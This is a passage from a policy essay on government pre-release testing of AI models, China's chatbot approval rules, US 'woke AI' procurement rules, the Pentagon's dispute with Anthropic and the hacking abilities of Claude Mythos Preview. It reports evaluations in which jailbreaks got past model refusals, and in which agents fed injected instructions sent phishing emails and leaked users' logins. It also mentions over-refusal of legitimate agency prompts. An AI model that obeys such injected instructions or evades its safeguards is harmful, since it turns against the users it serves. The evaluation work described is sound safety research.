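| Hacking, US: 40 public challenges | 32.5% solved | 35% |
| Hacking, UK: "apprentice"-level challenges | 36% solved | 29% |
| Improving another AI model, US (100% = best human improvement) | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering, UK | 66% solved | 64% |
| General reasoning, UK | 47% solved | 35% |

Some of these gaps are too small to mean anything. The American hacking scores amount to 13 and 14 challenges passed out of 40, a gap of 2.5 percentage points. The testers measured uncertainty by the standard error, which is the spread of scores across tasks divided by the square root of the number of tasks. For 13 passes out of 40, the standard error is about seven percentage points, so the gap does not show which model was better at hacking.

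In biology, CAISI used multiple-choice questions about practical research, and the model mostly scored well below human experts. When the testers gave it software tools, it beat the experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences. A test without tools would have missed that ability, the kind of false negative that worries testers most. The UK institute kept its biology results private.

The fourth domain was safeguards. Both institutes tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. These usually worked, as they had on other companies' models in earlier research. CAISI took its harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection that covers misinformation as well as weapons and cybercrime. This was the closest the test came to political speech, but CAISI was checking whether known jailbreaks could defeat the model's refusals, not what the model ought to refuse.

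The institutes warned against treating the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release. They had little time for testing, and users would probably find better ways to draw out the model's abilities and evade its safeguards. The institutes had also spent far less on each task than a human expert would cost, so a determined attacker with more money might get further. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the science was not strong enough to "confidently rule out all risks".

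Neither institute could stop the release. Anthropic received the institutes' initial findings before launch and released the model on schedule, and the public saw the results four weeks later. TIME found that the UK institute, citing security and intellectual property, often did not disclose whether a company had acted on its findings. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the testing had made a model safer or whether the testers had asked for anything improper.

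The joint test of OpenAI's o1 in December showed a drawback of getting a model early. The version that US AISI and UK AISI (2024) received lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public one, and it had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The testers had to adapt their software and run the full set of tests twice, and they warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher. The version they tested solved 45 percent of the American hacking challenges, against 35 percent for the best comparison model, but on the British apprentice-level tasks it tied at 46 percent. Hacking specialists from the NSA and CISA read the transcripts and judged how realistic the American tasks were, so security agencies were helping with unclassified tests well before the 2026 order gave the NSA a formal role.

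British access still depends on the companies' goodwill. In September 2026, Anthropic released a model without giving it to the UK institute first, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra days earlier, so this may have been a single decision rather than a policy.

### China's approval procedure

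China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on August 15, 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to models that a company uses only for research or in-house. If a public service could shape public opinion or mobilize people, the company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A weak public chatbot may therefore need approval even if a far more capable private model does not.

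The procedure now has four main stages:

1. The company assesses its own model. It samples the training data for illegal material, compiles a list of forbidden keywords and writes a bank of test questions.
2. It sends the results, the keywords and the questions to the regulator's provincial office.
3. Provincial officials test the model themselves and may ask for changes. They then pass the file to the national office.
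4. The national office issues a filing number and adds the service to a public list.

A company that builds an app on somebody else's approved model goes through a shorter registration with the local office.

The pass marks come from a technical document of February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A national standard replaced it in November 2025 and keeps the same approach. The 2024 document required at least 10,000 keywords and 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The first group of risks is political and includes damage to the country's image and calls to overthrow the socialist system. At least 90 percent of sampled answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on a forbidden list and could refuse no more than 5 percent of those on a permitted list. The permitted list had to include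 questions about China's political system and history, so a company could not pass with a model that refused every question about China.

The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials were also testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba and smaller companies with their own questions on sensitive subjects, including President Xi Jinping. An employee at one company said the company had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and that the whole process took months.

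The last stage, called *bei'an* ("putting on file"), works as a license because companies wait for a filing number before they launch, though the name suggests simple notification. The regulator often grants approval, and had approved 302 services by the end of 2024.

The security assessment here includes a mandatory political review. The 2024 document mentions biological weapons and self-replicating AI only as longer-term concerns. Passing such a review is little evidence that a model is secure in the sense CAISI tests for. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) cites a finding by the security firm Enkrypt AI that DeepSeek's R1, which does not answer questions about Tiananmen Square, was more likely than comparable American models to produce malicious code and material related to chemical and biological weapons. Enkrypt sells AI security, so its test is not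 neutral, but the result is consistent with what a model must do to pass the Chinese assessment.

A Chinese official who dislikes a model's answer can delay the launch until the company changes the answer, whereas a CAISI tester in 2024 could only suggest a change.

### The House Judiciary staff report

On December 18, 2024, the day CAISI published the o1 results, the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee and its subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government released a staff report, *Censorship's Next Frontier*. The report charged that the Biden administration was trying to control AI in order to suppress speech, as the staff believed it had done with social media. It called for keeping federal officials out of companies' decisions about misinformation and bias in their algorithms and training data, and for ending federal funding of what it called censorship research.

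Some of their evidence concerned research grants. In February 2024, the subcommittee had accused the National Science Foundation of paying universities and nonprofits to build tools for censoring posts "at scale". One was WiseDex, a University of Michigan project to help social-media companies find posts that broke their misinformation rules. Representative Harriet Hageman, a member of the subcommittee, presents the two reports as one story in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*. The grants are a fair subject for Congress but weak evidence about model testing, because they paid for software that sorts what people have written, and the foundation had no part in the August agreements.

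The staff also objected to the administration's pressure on AI developers to advance equity, prevent algorithmic discrimination and reduce "harmful and biased" output. This objection applies more directly to frontier models. A company that trains a model to avoid biased answers has to decide which answers are biased, which is partly a political judgment on subjects such as policing or immigration. A company that wants to stay on good terms with the government may also do more than anyone asked.

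Executive Order 14110 did connect this concern with testing. Its definition of red-teaming included looking for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", and companies had to report red-team results. A company might therefore have had to tell the government how its model handled political subjects such as race or sex. But the four subjects in the interim reporting rule did not include discrimination, and Trump rescinded the order before a permanent rule replaced the interim one.

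The evidence for the censorship charge is much weaker in the case of the August agreements. Three of the four domains in the Claude test, and all three in the o1 test, concerned biology, hacking or software. Even so, some of the institutes' work dealt with content. Kelly had said in July 2024 that CAISI's draft guidance on misuse covered synthetic depictions of events that never happened. The UK institute also tested whether models could manipulate users by changing their beliefs. A later government could use either kind of work for political ends, particularly if it kept the results private.

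To show that the testing agreements had led to censorship, the staff would have needed something like a message in which a tester asked Anthropic or OpenAI to change a model's answers on a political subject. Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group, later looked for such a message. *ADF asks Commerce Dept if Biden admin pressured AI developers* describes its request for CAISI records containing words such as "misinformation" and "bias". The request was sensible because a lawsuit like *Murthy* would need such a record.

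Senator Ted Cruz later took the charge further in a Senate Commerce Committee report that was mainly about CISA and social media. According to MeriTalk, he called ARIA, a NIST program that tested AI products for risks including hateful and offensive speech, part of a "censorship apparatus for AI". ARIA is better evidence for his case than the research grants, because it involved a federal agency judging what AI systems produced, and NIST meant the results to inform CAISI's work. But ARIA was separate from the pre-release tests, and it could not block a product either.

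### The case for the institute

CAISI's defenders mostly answered a different complaint, that safety work would slow American companies down. Before the House report, Kelly had argued that safety builds trust and so helps companies sell AI. Three months after the report, Brookings defended the institute as a voluntary testing service, like the one NIST has long run for facial-recognition software. Developers submit their algorithms, NIST measures their accuracy for people of different ages, sexes and racial backgrounds, and customers use the results to choose a product.

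Voluntary testing is a good answer to the fear of gatekeeping, because a company that can decline a test without penalty does not need the tester's permission. It is a weaker answer to the fear of content control. The Brookings article lists "persuasive disinformation" among the risks that developers need to manage and says policymakers want harmful bias kept under control, which would not much reassure a reader who already suspected that safety meant policing opinions.

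The suspicion was common among Republicans, but that did not mean they wanted to close the institute. *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (Basu, 2024) quoted the policy researcher Dean Ball, who wrote that many Republicans saw the AI safety movement as a progressive cause or as another attempt at "big tech censorship". Ball also thought a Republican administration would find it politically easier to do focused work on major AI risks. In the same article, Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, praised NIST's AI work as an efficient way to provide technical services across government. The Trump administration kept the institute under a new name. It abolished the reporting duty, but the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had never depended on that duty.

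## Political demands on AI output, January 2025 to March 2026

On January 20, 2025, President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 and signed an order titled *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship*, in which he accused the Biden administration of suppressing opinions it disliked. Mei argues that Trump's administration then restricted speech itself, for example by shutting Associated Press reporters out of press events because the agency would not use the place names the White House preferred. The record on AI is more mixed. Officials kept CAISI and its voluntary agreements, but they also set political conditions for selling AI to the government, and in early 2026 they tried to cut Anthropic off from much of its business after it argued with them in public.

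### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced CAISI's new name on June 3, 2025. In the announcement, he complained about censorship and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", then said that CAISI would keep commercial AI "secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025) noted the next day that the language was somewhat contradictory. Lutnick did not name anything the institute had censored, and the center, which tested models by invitation, had no power to impose standards.

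In the announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce also changed CAISI's tasks, telling it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The list did not include bias and discrimination, a focus Republicans had objected to. The department also told CAISI to look for "malign foreign influence" arising from the use of adversaries' AI systems. Because a model influences people mainly through its answers, the department had given CAISI a reason to examine foreign models' answers about politics in the same announcement that condemned censorship.

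### The order on "woke AI"

Seven weeks later, on July 23, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Federal agencies may now buy a large language model only if its developer followed two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking.** The model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
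- **Ideological neutrality.** The model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into the output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

One of the order's examples was a model that had changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in its pictures. Those were errors of fact, which the truth-seeking principle covers. The neutrality principle is harder to apply because the order's definition of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts like" critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. A sociology student would expect a model to explain these concepts, and a vendor cannot easily distinguish explaining a concept from incorporating it.

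The order applies to executive departments, the armed forces, independent agencies and government-owned corporations, but not to private sales. It says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market. New contracts must include the principles, and agencies must add them to existing contracts where practicable. If a vendor violates the principles and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model.

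Trump gave the White House budget office 120 days to write detailed guidance, with exceptions for national security systems where appropriate. He told it to let vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's question. Officials were to avoid demanding a model's weights where practicable. The budget office issued the guidance in December 2025 as memorandum M-26-04. It relies mainly on vendor documents, such as usage policies and descriptions of the model, and on a way for users to report bad answers. These requirements are much lighter than China's approval procedure, which uses keyword lists and pass marks.

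Critics see the order as viewpoint control through contracts, since it names only one side's ideas as dogma. Brookings asks what the rule means in practice, since it surely cannot require algorithms to favor discrimination. A vendor that is unsure will probably make its model cautious, and if it sells the same model to everybody, private users will get the cautious version too. Trump seemed to want an effect beyond government. At the signing, he encouraged "all American companies" to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

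The order presents its requirements as merely a choice about what the government buys. An agency that wants a model to explain veterans' benefits has good reason to insist on accurate answers, and no company is entitled to a federal contract. But the Supreme Court has limited what the government can demand in return for its money. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), it held that the government could not require American groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution to receive AIDS funds, because the condition controlled their speech outside the funded program.

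By that reasoning, a contract term is probably lawful if it shapes only the version an agency uses, but more doubtful if it makes the company retrain the model it sells to the public. The order leaves open which kind of term it requires, because its principles cover how a developer builds a model as well as what the model tells federal employees. Companies can supply separate versions, as Anthropic has done for national security users since March 2025.

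Brookings describes Trump's position on equity as the inverse of Biden's. Both presidents took an interest in how models handle race and sex. Biden's order only listed discriminatory output as something testers might look for, but a company that breaks Trump's principles can lose a contract.

The 2025 order gave CAISI no role in judging neutrality. According to NIST, CAISI has since agreed to help the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, evaluate models for its USAi platform. CAISI's testers now work close to the officials who must apply the order.

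### CAISI's political scores for Chinese models

CAISI has scored the political content of models from China, where regulators help decide what a public chatbot may answer. It published its first such evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, on September 30, 2025. Trump's AI Action Plan, released on the same day as the "woke AI" order, had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, including public ones and private ones it had built with universities and other agencies.

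DeepSeek's models did poorly on security. In one test, models working as agents in a simulated environment came across malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents using R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow those instructions. Some sent phishing emails or gave away the user's login details. In another test, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

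For the political test, CAISI asked sensitive questions and checked the answers for Chinese Communist Party narratives it considered inaccurate or misleading. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many of these narratives as the American models, though that ratio makes the problem sound bigger than it was. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 followed misleading party talking points in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese answers to one set of questions.

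In November, CAISI gave a larger set of questions to Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports the results as a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of party talking points that a model agreed with per question. Kimi scored about 26 percent in Chinese, similar to R1-0528, but only 7 percent in English and less in Spanish and Arabic. These scores are not comparable with those from September because CAISI had changed the questions.

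The score measures how far a model repeats official claims, though NIST presents it as a measure of censorship. A model that changed the subject could score well while hiding a great deal. Answers also depend on how someone asks. A researcher at the Internet Governance Project (2025) got R1 to call Xi Jinping a dictator and to describe forced labor in Xinjiang without advanced jailbreaks.

There is a reasonable case for testing this, because a company that builds a product on an open-weight model would want to know whether a foreign government had shaped the model's answers. CAISI could also only publish a score, not make DeepSeek change anything. But somebody in the US government had to decide which political claims were misleading. CAISI ran the test on American models too, including GPT-5, for comparison, so it already has a way to score their political answers. It could use the same method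 with a different list of claims to produce a "woke" score.

Lutnick made CAISI look less impartial when he cited the DeepSeek results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The security findings are less open to suspicion of bias, because an agent that sends phishing emails is faulty whatever the tester's politics. The political scores would be more credible if they came from a body that did not also examine unreleased American models.

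CAISI's later evaluations suggest that political scoring did not become routine. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covered only capability and cost. DeepSeek's own figures showed V4 performing on par with American models about two months old. CAISI, which included some non-public tasks in its tests, found V4 closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Government testing can be most useful for checking claims like these, since developers can choose which results to advertise.

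In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AISI tested only the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. Neither evaluation reported a political score.

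### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over how the military could use the company's model, Claude. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser terms than ordinary customers and could, for example, use Claude in offensive cyber operations. But the terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or see what the Pentagon asked Claude.

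In autumn 2025, officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". It gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI made possible. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract.

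Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from certain defense contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that using the Act would mean the company was essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

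Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The formal letter of designation reached the company on March 4. By then the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had begun removing Claude. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

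### The government's reasons

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). The department objected to letting a supplier set the limits. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk.

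Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, gave the security reasons in a four-page memo dated March 2, three days after the public announcements. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also wrote that the company had demanded a role in approving operational decisions and that its leadership had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation.

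The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues more broadly that a supplier that can withhold critical technology, alter it, or attach conditions to its use can create an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. That risk is a good reason for the military to avoid depending on one supplier, but a weaker reason for calling a supplier a saboteur because of two contract terms that the Pentagon had worked under for two years.

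The California case weakened Michael's specific claims. Anthropic showed, without contradiction, that it could not reach or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other "black box" model. The "approval role" referred to a meeting at which, by Michael's own account, Anthropic had said the Pentagon could call to ask for an exception to one of the company's limits. Before the sanctions, Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation Michael mentioned.

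The government's remaining worry was that Anthropic might secretly train its moral and policy judgments into a model before delivery. A supplier could do that, and a model's refusals can cause trouble even when nobody intends them to. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for use, and the government's file contained no explanation of why those tests would miss a hidden bias. Giving testers access to the model was also an obvious alternative to punishing the company, but the file contained no discussion of it.

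### The lawsuits and the retaliation argument

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court | Federal appeals court |
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| First ruling | March 26: sanctions blocked | April 8: designation left in force |
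| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

The early split meant Anthropic could not work on Pentagon contracts but could still sell to other agencies. Defense contractors could use Claude, but not in Pentagon work.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), EFF, the Cato Institute and two other groups supported Anthropic in both courts, filing FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in California. According to EFF's summary, they argued that the administration was punishing an uncooperative company and that its security concerns were not the real motive. EFF also thinks the sanctions were a warning to other companies to follow the government's wishes or face the same treatment.

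The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic in the Washington case from 149 former judges, former military leaders, and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. The only brief supporting the government came from the America First Policy Institute.

In California, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the sanctions would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that its speech was a substantial reason for the sanctions. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without that speech. The government argued that a contract negotiation is not speech. Lin, relying partly on *NRA v. Vullo*, held that Anthropic's public argument about weapons and surveillance was protected even though it concerned a contract. She did not need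 to decide whether Claude's output is speech, because the company's own statements were enough.

Officials' own statements made their motive unusually easy to prove, and were more direct evidence than the plaintiffs had in *Murthy v. Missouri*. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his announcement, and Michael said in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

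The government replied that it would have made the same assessment if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. It also argued that it would not have kept negotiating if speech were the problem. Talks continued, and on the morning of March 4 Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". Lin took this as evidence against the government, since officials were still privately seeking a deal with a company they had just called a danger to national security. By April, officials were also discussing how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos. Nobody at the Pentagon had raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

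Lin's conclusion is convincing, especially about the widest sanctions. Fear of sabotage in weapons systems does not explain why a company that sells boots to the Army should have to stop using Claude in its payroll office. That fear might justify buying from another company, which Lin left the Pentagon free to do. She also found that the designation broke the law it relied on, which concerns sabotage by an adversary, and that Anthropic had not had a fair chance to respond beforehand. Her order permanently blocked the designation under that law, according to MeriTalk.

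The Washington judges gave the Pentagon more deference. In April, they declined to suspend the other designation after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had enough grounds to consider Claude a risk covered by the law. Katsas also found that Hegseth had not exceeded his constitutional powers. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

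Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, though they disagree about whether officials violated the Constitution. The September decision keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in the case, criticizes the court for broadening what counts as a supply-chain risk and creating more uncertainty for contractors. A company deciding whether to refuse a request for early access to a model has the same reason to worry, even if the request is formally voluntary.

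On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

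## The security case after Claude Mythos, April and May 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company did not plan to release it to the public. It gave about 50 organizations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. Within a month, White House officials were considering a formal government role in vetting new models, although President Trump had ended his predecessor's reporting requirement for AI developers on his first day back in office.

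Some accounts confuse Mythos Preview with Mythos 5, the later model that Anthropic took offline in June. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), for example, dates Mythos 5 to April.

### What Mythos Preview could do

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's staff tested the model. They put a program and its source code on a computer isolated from the internet and gave the model a one-paragraph request to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a demonstration. Many copies of the model worked at once on different files, and another copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

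The model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The search that found it took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

To attack through a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something harmful. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but bad at exploiting them. When Anthropic gave it a set of Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, had already fixed, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines an attacker who has taken over a web page, so these exploits alone would not be enough to break into an ordinary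 user's computer. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to hack. Its hacking ability came with general improvements in programming and reasoning, so another company could produce a similar model while trying only to make its models better at programming.

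Outsiders could check little of this in April because more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic kept the details secret to protect users. It published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the secret documents. These would let it prove later that it had held the documents, but not that their contents were sound.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AISI, reports that the model solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could do before April 2025. The institute also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms,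 so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target.

In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the model completed the same attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that Mythos Preview had an early version and a much stronger April version, and that Anthropic's partners received the stronger one. AISI's first results therefore probably understated the capabilities of the model those partners had.

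### A private company chooses the early users

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 partners in the early-access program of the same name: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also got the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the program later added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. In October, Anthropic moved to three access tiers that security professionals can apply for.

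Starting with software makers is sensible, because a repair to Windows or Linux protects millions of people who never use the model. But Anthropic was also acting as a gatekeeper, since it alone decided who could search their systems with the best tool available. Participants were to pay for access once their free credits ran out. The company suggested that an independent body might eventually be better placed to run such work. So when officials began to discuss a government role in choosing early users, the practical alternative was to let one company choose, and no court or voter had any say in that either.

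### The change of mind in Washington

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of large financial firms to discuss the model, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. On April 17, Boak and O'Brien (2026) reported in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* that Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, planned to meet Dario Amodei about it. Seven weeks earlier, Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. By early May, the White House was writing guidance to let agencies get around the Pentagon's supply-chain designation and use the company's new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

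Officials agreed that something had to be done but disagreed about what. Some wanted the government to see new models before their release without being able to block them. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, went further on May 6, saying that future models might be released only after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). That would amount to a license, because a drug company may not sell a new medicine until the regulator approves it.

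Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026), in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*, describe a turf clash in which Bessent complained that a top White House cyber official was moving too slowly. According to a source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI used by federal, state and local governments was already under way before Mythos was announced, so not all of the government's activity was a response to Mythos.

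### From a discovered flaw to an installed patch

The protective argument for early access depends on five things happening in order:

1. Testers learn what a model can do before attackers have anything like it.
2. Defenders use the model to find flaws and report them.
3. The people who maintain the software write patches.
4. Hospitals, utilities and banks install the patches.
5. The developer releases the model.

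Learning about the model first mostly worked. Anthropic's staff had been studying it for about a month when they announced it, and some partners had used it for several weeks. But unauthorized access makes such a head start less valuable, and SingerLewak's *Anthropic’s Mythos Preview* cites Reuters and Bloomberg reports from April 21 that unauthorized users had got into the model.

The May 22 update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, and the model estimated that they contained 6,202 such flaws. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real but only 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. That is a good record for an automated search, but if the remaining flaws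 follow the same pattern, more than a third of the 6,202 would prove false or less serious than estimated.

Checking takes skilled people, and so does reading the reports. Some maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down.

By the same date, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Across all severities, they had patched 97 of 1,596, according to Coopersmith's post to an open-source security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) found "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details.

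Anthropic gave three explanations. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and much of that time remained. Some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. And the system for repairing open-source software was already overloaded. Later figures support the last explanation. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had counted 5,087 reported flaws and 629 patched ones on its public dashboard. Even if all 629 were among the 1,596 flaws reported by May 22, about 60 percent of those early flaws would still have had no known patch after more than five months, so the 90-day window can no longer be the main reason. Some of the reports may be wrong, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without an outside check, and maintainers may decide that a real flaw is not worth fixing.

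Organizations that pay people to repair their own code did much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Companies using an Anthropic security product with a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Patches only help once they are installed. Verizon's 2026 data breach report, which covers more than 13,000 organizations, looked at flaws that CISA lists as known to be used by attackers. In 2025, organizations took a median of 43 days to fully patch such a flaw, up from 32 the year before, and fully patched only 26 percent of them, according to CyberScoop.

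Hospitals are slower to fix security flaws. The security-testing company Cobalt found that health care organizations had resolved only 57.4 percent of serious findings, with a median time to resolution of 58 days (Sutherland, 2025, *Healthcare Resolves Less Than Two-Thirds of “Serious” Security Findings*). The half-life was 244 days, presumably because it also accounts for unresolved findings, while the median covers only resolved ones. According to *UPGRADE*, a page from the US government's health research agency, ARPA-H, patching health care technology at scale takes over a year. Hospitals have many connected devices and small IT staffs, and they cannot easily switch off equipment that patients need while staff test an update.

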